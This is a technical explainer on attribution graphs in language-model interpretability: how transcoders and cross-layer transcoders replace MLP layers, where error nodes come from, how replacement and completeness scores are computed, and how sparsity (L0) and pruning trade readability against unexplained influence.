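# Sparsity penalties, skip connections and error nodes in attribution graphs

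## Attribution graphs, transcoders and error nodes

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one prediction on one prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of the prompt, internal components that a person can label, and candidate next words. Each edge is weighted by how much one node contributed to a later one. For example, Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) includes the graph for this prompt. One path leads from components for Dallas to components for Texas and then to components that promote "Austin", while a shortcut bypasses Texas.

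The labelled components of an attribution graph are features of transcoders, not of the language model itself. Transcoders are auxiliary networks that researchers train to imitate the model's MLP layers with few units active at a time. The imitation is never perfect, and the remaining error enters the graph as error nodes, which affect the prediction but have no label and no visible cause. Researchers can shrink the error nodes by letting more features be active, which makes the graph bigger. They can also add an affine skip term, a dense linear map alongside the features, but the influence that passes through it is unlabelled.

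*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) showed how to trace circuits through transcoders in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to transcoders that span several layers, included error nodes, and gave the attribution graph its present form. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library that implements this algorithm.

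### The MLP layer and its neurons

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, the residual stream. Layers take turns adding to it. An attention layer brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then processes each position by itself:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

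Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attribution depends on this, because when a later component takes a dot product with the stream, the result is a sum of separate contributions, each from a known source.

The obstacle is the MLP, which multiplies its input by a matrix, puts the resulting numbers (the neurons) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to form its output. A typical neuron fires on several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron serves many concepts. Neurons are also seldom exactly zero, as Hanna and Ameisen point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), so there is no short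 list of active ones to examine.

This case against neurons is weaker than it looked a few years ago. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested whether a judge could tell texts that activate one unit from texts that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only their strongest activations, but worse when it used the full range. Across 13 open-source transcoders, about half of the features active in late layers were near copies of single neurons. Transcoders are probably worth using mostly in early layers and for fine-grained concepts such as particular word pairs, which single neurons hardly ever represent cleanly.

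### What a transcoder learns

A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output. In the simplest kind, the per-layer transcoder (PLT), each layer gets its own. For MLP input $x$ it computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$, the input direction it responds to. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, which is scaled by the feature's activation and added to the output. The activation function $f$ keeps activations from going negative and sets most of them to zero. A transcoder has many more features than the residual stream has dimensions. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used for the Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features in every layer. Having more features reduces the need to represent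 several concepts with one unit.

To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and the tokens that its decoder vector promotes. They can identify some features from their weights alone. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small whose strongest inputs come from fragments such as "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", and inferred that it fires on Polish and similar surnames.

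Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}$$

The transcoder's training loss adds the squared distance between the true and predicted MLP outputs to the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. When $\lambda$ is zero, the transcoder can use hundreds of features on every token if each improves the prediction a little. When $\lambda$ is very large, the loss is lowest when no features activate, and the prediction then captures almost none of the output. Every usable transcoder falls between these extremes, and its position is usually measured by L0, the average number of features active on a token. Some activation functions fix L0 directly and need no penalty, but there is still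 a tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy.

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a feature write to more than one layer. A feature at layer $\ell$ reads the residual stream there and contributes to the MLP outputs of layer $\ell$ and all later layers. Writing $a^{\ell}$ for the activations of the features at layer $\ell$, Ameisen and colleagues define

$$a^{\ell} = f(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

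so that features from layer $\ell$ and every layer below it share the work of predicting the output at layer $\ell$. The loss has the same two parts, now summed over layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i} \rVert\, a^{\ell}_i\right)$$

Here $W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}$ contains all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $c$ is a second constant. The tanh levels off, so a strongly active feature is penalized only slightly more than a moderately active one. The tanh includes the decoder length because training could otherwise shrink the activations and lengthen the decoder vectors, which would avoid the penalty without making the transcoder any sparser.

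A sparse autoencoder, an older tool, finds sparse features in a model's activations by reconstructing those same activations. It describes what the model represents before and after an MLP but doesn't replace the MLP, so an earlier feature still affects a later one through thousands of neurons, and the effect changes from input to input. A transcoder bypasses those neurons by predicting the MLP's output from its input. Once the researcher has accounted for attention, an active feature in one layer affects a feature in the next only through additions and matrix multiplications.

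### Building the graph on one prompt

The construction has five steps.

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record the input and output of every MLP at every token position, the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one), and the denominators that the normalisation layers divide by.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and the denominators at their recorded values. An attention head now only multiplies by fixed matrices, so everything between one MLP and the next is linear.
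3. Replace each MLP with its transcoder, and list the features that are active at each position.
4. Subtract the transcoder's prediction from the recorded MLP output, and add the difference back in the same place.
5. For every active feature and every output logit (the score of a candidate next token), compute an edge from each earlier node.

Steps 1 to 4 produce the local replacement model, which is valid only for this prompt. Unlike the local model, the plain replacement model substitutes transcoders for the MLPs without any correction, so an error in an early layer changes the input to the next transcoder, and the errors compound. In the best case Ameisen and colleagues report, a CLT with 10 million features on an 18-layer research model, the plain replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts.

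Because attention is frozen, the graph shows which information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it, and a better transcoder would not change that. For example, given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to what followed "Aunt" the first time. Ameisen and colleagues report that the graph for such a prompt only traces the prediction back to the earlier "Sally".

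Each edge in step 5 is the activation of the source node times a linear weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

For two PLT features at the same token position, leaving attention and the frozen scaling aside, the weight is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. If the source has activation 4 and the dot product is 0.5, the edge is 2. This is the formula of Dunefsky and colleagues, and its attraction for them was that the dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it also describes the connection on every other prompt. With attention heads in between, and with features that write to several layers, the weight becomes a sum:

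$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W^{\ell_s \to \ell}_{\text{dec},s}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W^{\ell_t}_{\text{enc},t}$$

The matrix $J$ is the sum of all the frozen linear routes, through attention heads or straight along the residual stream, from where the source writes to where the target reads. For a PLT feature the sum has a single term. When the target is a logit, the vector that the model uses to score that token replaces the encoder vector. A single backward pass from the target, with gradients blocked at the MLP outputs and at the frozen quantities, computes all of its incoming edges. Hanna and Ameisen needed seconds per graph for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

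For a CLT without bias terms, a feature's incoming edges sum exactly to its pre-activation, the input to $f$. (If a transcoder has biases, they add a constant.) The graph therefore accounts for all of each feature's input, provided that error nodes are included as sources.

### Where error nodes come from

The difference in step 4 is a vector:

$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

The error $e^{\ell}$ is the true MLP output at layer $\ell$ minus the predicted output. The graph has one error node for every layer and token position, so a 20-token prompt in a 36-layer model has 720 of them, however good the transcoders are. Edges from an error node to later features and logits follow the same rule as edges from any other source, except that $e^{\ell}$ replaces the activation times the decoder vector.

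No edges lead into an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". In the original model, the remainder that the node represents does have causes, because it is a function of the MLP's input, $\text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}(x)$, and that input depends on everything upstream. A feature has an encoder vector that specifies how much each upstream node matters, but the remainder does not. To get one, a researcher would have to go back to the neurons that the transcoder was meant to replace. The graph therefore keeps the remainder's value on this prompt as a constant and drops the function that produced it.

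Adding the errors back makes the local replacement model exact. Prediction plus error equals the true MLP output at every layer, so each later layer receives the same input as in the original run, and the logits are unchanged. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to a diffusion model with text and image streams, describes the match as exact up to floating-point error.

But this exactness holds for any transcoder, because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder misses. If a broken transcoder outputs zero on every input, its error is the whole MLP output. The local replacement model still reproduces the original's logits, but the graph contains no features. A perfect match on the prompt is therefore no evidence that the graph explains anything. The replacement and completeness scores are used to judge that, because they measure how much of the influence on the prediction passes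 through features and how much starts in error nodes. The match also does not show that features interact in the same way as the original model's parts. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

When error nodes dominate an attribution graph, researchers cannot trace the circuit further. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals, which it refused. Refusal features were active at the start of the reply, but almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, so the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal. This is an extreme case, because such text is unlike most of the transcoder's training data. But in a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and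 colleagues say that in many cases error nodes are too prevalent for anyone to trace the important circuits. In the Haiku study, researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, partly because the graphs also do not explain attention.

### One output with 5 features and with 50

Suppose an MLP output at one token has length 10, so its squared length is 100. Two transcoders of the same design reconstruct it, one with 5 active features and the other with 50. The numbers in the table are invented, and the last two rows assume that every layer of a 36-layer model behaves the same way on a 20-token prompt.

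| Invented example | 5 active features per layer | 50 active features per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the remainder | 40 | 30 |
| Remainder as a share of the squared output | 40% | 30% |
| Length of the error vector | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Feature nodes in the whole graph | 3,600 | 36,000 |
| Error nodes in the whole graph | 720 | 720 |

Using ten times as many features shortens the error vector from 6.3 to 5.5, but it also gives the graph ten times as many feature nodes and about a hundred times as many possible edges between them. The graph still has the same 720 error nodes, each a little weaker. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the error vectors affect later features, which the percentage of squared error doesn't measure. If a later feature takes 8 units of input from this output, the error node might supply 3 of them in the sparse version and 2 in the dense one,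 or hardly any in either, because an error vector affects a feature only to the extent that it points along that feature's encoder vector.

The drop from 40% to 30% is deliberately modest. It follows a curve that *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted to CLTs trained on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base. On that curve, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is proportional to $k^{-0.13}$, where $k$ is the number of active features per layer. Doubling $k$ lowers the FVU by about 9%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about a quarter. The paper's CLTs had $k$ from 5 to 20, so applying the curve at $k = 50$ is an extrapolation.

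Remainders of this size are normal in real transcoders. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had a normalised error of 21.7% at a whole-model L0 of 235. On the smaller 18-layer model, they reached 11.5% at a whole-model L0 of 88. The best CLT of Zhuo and colleagues left 27% of the variance unexplained with 360 active features over 36 layers. The error also varies considerably with depth. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer 10 features, the unexplained share was between 5% and 12% in the first few layers and under 4% in the last, but above 40% in layers 15 to 19. An error node in the middle of that model therefore accounts for a much larger share of the MLP's output than one near either end.

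## Measuring readability and error-node share

Anyone comparing two transcoders needs to know how hard their graphs are to read and how much of each prediction starts in error nodes. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures neither. Readability has several rough measures, all with large gaps. For error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues defined two scores, replacement and completeness, which many later papers on circuit tracing report.

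### Counting features, nodes and edges

L0 takes the least compute to measure because it doesn't require a graph. Researchers count it either per layer or over the whole model, and the two are easy to confuse. The average can also hide large differences between layers. In one CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained, one layer averaged 1.35 active features per token and another averaged 28.49.

The number of feature nodes in an unpruned graph is the whole-model L0 times the number of tokens. At the L0 of 88 that Ameisen and colleagues reached on their 18-layer model, a 20-token prompt produces 1,760 feature nodes. If the features are spread evenly over the layers, there are about three quarters of a million possible edges between them. A graph of that size is too large to read, so researchers prune it first. Even after pruning, the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues often contain hundreds of nodes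 and tens of thousands of edges. A node count is therefore hard to interpret without the pruning settings.

These counts also don't measure how hard each node is to understand. A graph with 60 nodes in six obvious groups is easier to read than one with 20 nodes that nobody can label. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that no feature was active on all twelve. Each "say during" feature was active in only some of the contexts, so a graph can contain several nodes that a person would read as one. Researchers group such nodes by hand into supernodes.

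### Scoring the labels with detection and fuzzing

Automated interpretability scores test whether features have usable labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for sparse autoencoders, and the same procedure works for transcoders. One language model reads 40 short passages in which a feature is active, with the active tokens highlighted, and describes what they have in common. Another model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages.

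In detection scoring, the model predicts whether each passage as a whole activates the feature. The test mixes activating and non-activating passages, so a description scores lower if it is too broad or too narrow. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the model predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens.

Suppose a feature fires on the word "the" only in legal contracts, and its description is "the word 'the'". The description would score well on fuzzing, because it picks out the right token within each passage, but badly on detection, because nearly every English passage contains "the". Paulo and colleagues suggest using both scores to catch cases like this.

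Both scores depend on what activates a feature, but some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write. In Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that promotes words related to reputation. No simple property of the input text predicts when it is active, and its detection score is 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. The last steps of an attribution graph often pass through such features, like the ones that promote "Austin" in the Dallas example, so a low detection score there doesn't mean the node is unreadable.

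These tests also rarely catch some wrong labels. From example texts alone, Ameisen and colleagues took one feature to represent any sum ending in 5, when it actually represents adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. A detection test would reveal this mistake only if its non-activating passages included sums such as 7 + 8, which random text rarely contains. The mistake doesn't affect error nodes either, because labels don't change what the transcoder computes.

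High scores don't even require a trained language model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights. In many settings, their features scored about as well as those from trained models, presumably because even a random network represents different words differently. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report a related result in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, where sparse autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

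The scores are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored sparse autoencoders on two language models while varying the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of those descriptions. Together these choices explained more of the variance in every score than the autoencoder's architecture, which accounted for at most 11%.

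Detection was the most stable of the four scores tested. When the descriptions were reworded without changing their meaning, stable differences between features still made up 82% of the variance in detection scores on one model and 93% on the other. For fuzzing, the figures were 24% and 27%. But even for detection, the ten best features from two random draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Averages over many features were more stable. On the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora.

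The mean detection score over a few hundred features can be used to compare two transcoders if the same pipeline scores both and the difference is not small. The score of a single node in a graph is much less reliable, and so is a comparison between scores from different papers.

### From edges to influence

An attribution graph already contains an edge weight $A_{s \to t}$ for every direct effect. The replacement and completeness scores also need the indirect effects, because most nodes influence the output through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target:

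$$\hat{A}_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}$$

The inputs of every node now sum to one. For example, if a feature has an edge of 3 from another feature and an edge of −1 from an error node, 0.75 of its input comes from the other feature and 0.25 from the error node. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would make all of its input come from the other feature.

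The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Squaring the matrix adds up the strengths of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, cubing it does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

The graph has no loops, so every power of $\hat{A}$ beyond the length of the longest path is zero, and the sum has finitely many nonzero terms. Multiplying $I + \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \cdots$ by $I - \hat{A}$ cancels everything except $I$, so the two are inverses. Subtracting $I$ removes the zero-length paths from each node to itself.

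Another way to think of $B$ is as a random walk that starts at the logit $t$ and goes backwards. At each node, the walk moves to one of the inputs, with a probability equal to that input's share. $B_{t,v}$ is the probability that the walk passes through node $v$. The walk can stop only at a node without inputs, which is either a token embedding or an error node, so the probabilities of all these endings sum to one. The replacement score is the probability of ending at an embedding:

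$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{embeddings}} B_{t,e} = 1 - \sum_{r\,\in\,\text{errors}} B_{t,r}$$

The sum over error nodes is the error-node share.

The completeness score grades each step separately. Let $f_v$ be the share of node $v$'s direct input that comes from embeddings and features. Completeness is the average of $f_v$ over all features and the logit, weighted by influence:

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

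Zhuo and colleagues write out both formulas and give the logit a weight of one. A node whose input is 90% explained adds 0.9 times its weight to the numerator, even if everything further upstream is error.

If a graph has several output tokens, Ameisen and colleagues weight each one by its probability. By default, Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set already makes up 95% of the probability. Zhuo and colleagues use only the most likely token. Two tools can therefore give different scores for the same transcoder on the same prompt.

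### A toy graph by hand

An example graph has one embedding, two features (F1 and F2), two error nodes (R1 and R2) and one logit. F1 takes all its input from the embedding. F2 takes 0.7 from F1 and 0.3 from R1. The logit takes 0.5 from F2, 0.2 from F1, 0.2 from R2 and 0.1 directly from the embedding. The table lists each node's influence on the logit by the number of edges in the path.

| Source | One edge | Two edges | Three edges | Total influence |
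|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Embedding | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| R1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| R2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The embedding's three-edge path, through F1 and F2, has strength 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Its other two paths bring the replacement score to 0.65. The error-node share is 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35. R1 supplies a larger fraction of its target's input than R2 does, but it contributes less to the prediction because only half of the logit's input comes through F2.

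For completeness, the explained shares are 1 for F1, 0.7 for F2 and 0.8 for the logit:

$$\frac{0.55 \times 1 + 0.50 \times 0.7 + 1 \times 0.8}{0.55 + 0.50 + 1} = \frac{1.70}{2.05} \approx 0.83$$

The same table gives the average path length. Ameisen and colleagues use this to measure readability, because shorter paths leave a reader fewer links to interpret. They average over paths from embeddings to logits, weighting each path by its strength. Here the average is (0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.35 × 3) / 0.65, or about 2.4 edges.

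The average path length excludes paths that start in error nodes, so a better transcoder can make a graph look slightly less readable. If R1 disappeared and F2 took all of its input from F1, the replacement score would rise to 0.80, but the average path length would also rise, from 2.4 to 2.5, because the longest path would gain strength.

A short path may also leave out steps that the original model takes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length 7 in the PLT graph that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, Copenhagen features appeared only in layer 1. The CLT graph is much easier to read, but if the original model does build up the concept layer by layer, the graph doesn't show it.

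### How errors compound along a chain

If every node in a chain takes 0.9 of its input from the node before it and 0.1 from an error node, the replacement score is 0.9³, or 0.73, with three steps between the embedding and the logit, and 0.9⁷, or 0.48, with seven. The completeness score is 0.9 in both cases because every node is 90% explained. To keep a replacement score of 0.73 over seven steps, each step would have to be about 95.6% explained, which means cutting the error per step by more than half.

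For any single graph, the two scores have an exact relationship. The random walk stops as soon as it enters an error node, so it can enter only one. The probabilities of stepping into an error node, added up over the whole walk, therefore equal the error-node share. Dividing by the average number of steps $N$ gives the average error per step:

$$1 - \text{Completeness} = \frac{1 - \text{Replacement}}{N}, \qquad N = \sum_v B_{t,v}$$

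In the toy graph, 0.35 / 2.05 is 0.17, as expected. $N$ includes walks that end in error nodes, so it differs slightly from the average path length.

The formula helps explain published scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a library for training CLTs, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The best CLT of Zhuo and colleagues, on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 0.617 and 0.902. Both pairs imply walks of roughly four steps, though this is approximate because the scores are averages over prompts. The larger model's lower replacement score would then come mostly from a higher error per step, about 10% instead of 5%, rather than from longer walks. Walk length often matters more when comparing PLTs with CLTs. A PLT can have almost the same completeness score as a CLT but a much lower replacement score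 because its walks are longer.

Replacement is the more useful score for someone who wants to trace a prediction all the way back to the prompt. A graph with a completeness of 0.9 can still lose half of the influence before it reaches the embeddings.

### Where the scores mislead

Taking absolute values hides cancellation. Suppose a feature receives +10 from one feature, −9 from another and +1 from an error node. Its net input is 2, and half of that comes from the error node. With absolute values, the error node's share is only 1/20, or 5%. Absolute values can also overstate the effect of error nodes. If two error nodes contribute +5 and −5, they have no net effect but count as 10 units of error.

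Using absolute values probably favours features over error nodes on balance. An error node is a single vector, so opposing contributions inside it cancel before the absolute value is taken, while features have separate edges that all count in full. If the part a transcoder misses consists of contributions of +4 and −3, the error node's edge is 1. A transcoder that represented each contribution with its own feature would add 7 to the total for features.

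A transcoder with many active features can therefore score well without producing readable graphs. Zhuo and colleagues trained one CLT with JumpReLU, an activation function that gives each feature its own learned threshold. It had a whole-model L0 of 452 and left 32.2% of the variance unexplained, the most of the four designs they compared. Its replacement score of 0.589 was still the second best, ahead of the 0.577 scored by a design with an L0 of 360 and only 27.6% of the variance unexplained. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the higher score to the larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid error nodes.

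The extreme case treats every neuron as a feature. The neurons reproduce the MLP output exactly, so there is no error and both scores reach 1.0, but the graph has thousands of nodes per layer at every token. When Ameisen and colleagues use neurons as a baseline, they set activations below a threshold to zero, which makes the graph smaller but brings back the error nodes.

The scores also count influence that passes through frozen attention as fully explained, so the graph for the Aunt Sally prompt could have a replacement score close to 1 and still miss the step that matters. Direct edges from embeddings to the logit count as explained too, although no feature lies on them. If the transcoder in the toy graph were broken and always output zero, the replacement score would still be about 0.1, assuming none of the lost contributions cancelled.

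Despite these problems, the influence matrix does give some information about how features affect the output. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and recorded how much the output changed. A feature's influence on the logit predicted the change better than its direct edge to the logit or its activation did.

### Comparing transcoders at equal L0 on the same prompts

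A larger L0 tends to raise the replacement score, so the score means little without the L0 value. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained each of their GPT-2 transcoder designs at several levels of sparsity and plotted the replacement score against L0, which lets readers compare designs at the same L0. Comparing at equal L0 also deals with the neuron example, since a graph limited to a few hundred neurons per token would omit nearly all of them and no longer score 1.0. Reconstruction error is a poor substitute for the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues found that the two correlate strongly within one design, but that different designs with the same error have different replacement scores.

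The scores also depend on the prompts. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports both scores for graphs of 300 conversations with two, four or six turns. Both rose with conversation length, for reasons that are still unclear.

Research groups also select prompts differently. Ameisen and colleagues kept prompts where the model predicts the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Zhuo and colleagues required a rare next token that doesn't appear earlier in the prompt, which excludes simple copying. Prompts that allow copying would probably score higher, because frozen attention can carry the answer almost directly to the output.

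Some scores with the same name measure different things. Neuronpedia, a website for viewing attribution graphs, has versions for subgraphs that users assemble. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), these credit only features in one of the user's groups. Scores for pruned graphs usually count the removed nodes as error, so they are lower than scores for the full graph.

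A fair comparison uses the same prompts, the same scoring code and unpruned graphs, with transcoders that have the same whole-model L0. When matching L0 exactly is impractical, a result is still convincing if the transcoder with fewer active features scores higher, because the extra features should have helped the other one. For example, the best CLT of Zhuo and colleagues scored 0.617 on replacement with 360 active features, while the JumpReLU CLT scored 0.589 with 452 on the same 100 prompts.

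## Setting the number of active features and pruning the graph

Researchers can shrink an attribution graph at two points. During training, they can make the transcoder use fewer features on each token. Once they have a graph, they can delete the nodes that hardly affect the prediction. Both methods leave fewer nodes to read but more of the prediction unexplained, so it makes sense to choose them together. Someone who wants about 20 features per token in the finished graph could train for 20 and delete nothing, or train for 150 and delete most of them, but the two graphs would not be equally good.

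### Per-layer and whole-model counts

L0 can count the active features in one layer or across all layers, so the same value can describe a sparse transcoder or a dense one. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large open set of transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. For its per-layer transcoders (PLTs), L0 counts one layer at a time. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so its PLTs with an L0 of 100 have about 2,600 active features per token altogether. The best cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Zhuo and colleagues has an L0 of 360, counted across all 36 layers of its model. The PLTs therefore produce about seven times as many feature nodes as the CLT, even though their L0 is lower.

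The same release includes CLTs with an L0 of 50 or 150, and these are almost certainly whole-model counts. McDougall and colleagues build each CLT from the features of finished single-layer models. They set the initial target L0 based on the sum of the single-layer values, then lower it to the final value over 50,000 steps. Because the target starts as a sum over layers, it is presumably a total. If so, the PLTs labelled 10 have more active features per token than the CLT labelled 150.

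| Transcoders | Stated number | What it counts | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues, PLTs for Gemma 3 1B | 10 or 100 | One layer | 260 or 2,600 |
| McDougall and colleagues, CLTs for Gemma 3 1B | 50 or 150 | Probably the whole model | 50 or 150 |
| Zhuo and colleagues, CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base | 10 | One layer, on average | 360 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, CLT for the 18-layer model | 88 | The whole model | 88 |
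| Ameisen and colleagues, CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku | 235 | The whole model | 235 |

Other sources also need to be checked for whether they count active features per layer or across the whole model. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses transcoders that keep the 128 strongest features at each MLP layer, which would be 4,096 per token in a 32-layer model. Shabalin and Piotrowski call an L0 of 10 to 100 the practical range for attribution graphs. They appear to mean the total across the whole model, because they also prune graphs to between 10 and 100 features per token.

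The whole-model count also determines how long a graph takes to compute, since every active feature needs its own backward pass. On a 20-token prompt, the Gemma 3 1B PLTs would need about 52,000 backward passes with an L0 of 100 and about 5,200 with an L0 of 10.

### The targets that researchers chose

Ameisen and colleagues aimed for a whole-model L0 in the low hundreds because, in early trials, values in that range gave graphs they could interpret in their viewing tool. They don't report a measurement behind the choice.

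They also found that the right sparsity penalty can depend on the transcoder's size. On the 18-layer model, L0 stayed roughly constant when they used the same penalty for every CLT size. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, L0 rose as they added features, so they had to increase the penalty with size.

McDougall and colleagues let the user choose the number of active features. They trained PLTs with L0s of 10 and 100 for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, and with L0s of 10, 50 and 150 for four layers of each model. They trained CLTs only for the two smallest models.

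One of their results weakens the case for very low L0 values. On sparse autoencoders for Gemma 3 1B, a higher L0 improved reconstruction and made no significant difference to automated interpretability scores. This is slightly surprising, because a higher L0 makes the average feature activate more often, and they also found that features which activate more often score a little worse. With about 16,000 features, the average feature is active on 0.06% of tokens at an L0 of 10 and 0.6% at an L0 of 100. Both rates are low, which may be why the scores hardly changed. If transcoders behave in the same way, the main drawback of a higher L0 is the larger number of nodes, rather than worse labels.

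Setting L0 very high can also erase the advantage of transcoders over the MLP's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two on 30 prompts, keeping only the most active neurons so that both had the same L0. At an L0 between 10 and 100, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but another group of transcoders, trained with TopK, did not. As L0 grows, the neurons' score approaches 1.0, so any advantage that transcoders have must eventually disappear, and it may already be small with thousands of active features per token.

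### What a higher L0 gains

Lindsey and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of sparsity levels, using GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They trained several transcoder designs on 100 million tokens each, at a range of L0 values, and scored the unpruned graphs on 260 prompts. They counted L0 per token over the whole graph.

To keep the comparison fair, both designs had roughly the same number of parameters. The PLTs had 131,072 features per layer and the CLTs had 32,768. A PLT feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector, so the 12 layers need 24 × 131,072, or about 3.1 million vectors. A CLT feature also has one encoder vector, but it has 12 decoder vectors if it is in the first layer, 11 if it is in the second, and so on. One feature from each layer therefore adds up to 12 encoder vectors and 78 decoder vectors, so the CLT needs 90 × 32,768, or about 2.9 million vectors.

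GPT-2's internal vector for the first token of any text is unusually long, which distorts the scores. To correct for this, the researchers put an end-of-text token in front of every prompt and left that token out of the attribution.

Within each design, the replacement score generally rose with L0, but different designs had different scores at the same L0. A smaller set of tests on Llama 3.2 1B showed similar relationships. The training runs were short, and Zhuo and colleagues used 32 times as many tokens (3.2 billion) for each CLT. The comparisons between sparsity levels are therefore probably more reliable than the scores themselves.

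For reconstruction error, the curve of Zhuo and colleagues gives more precise figures. With $k$ active features per layer, FVU is proportional to $k^{-0.13}$, which works out to roughly these values for their CLTs:

| Active features per layer | Active features per token | FVU on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 180 | 29.6% |
| 10 | 360 | 27.1% |
| 20 | 720 | 24.7% |

Four times as many feature nodes lower the FVU by about five percentage points. To halve it, $k$ would have to grow by a factor $r$ such that

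$$r^{-0.13} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad r = 2^{1/0.13} \approx 207$$

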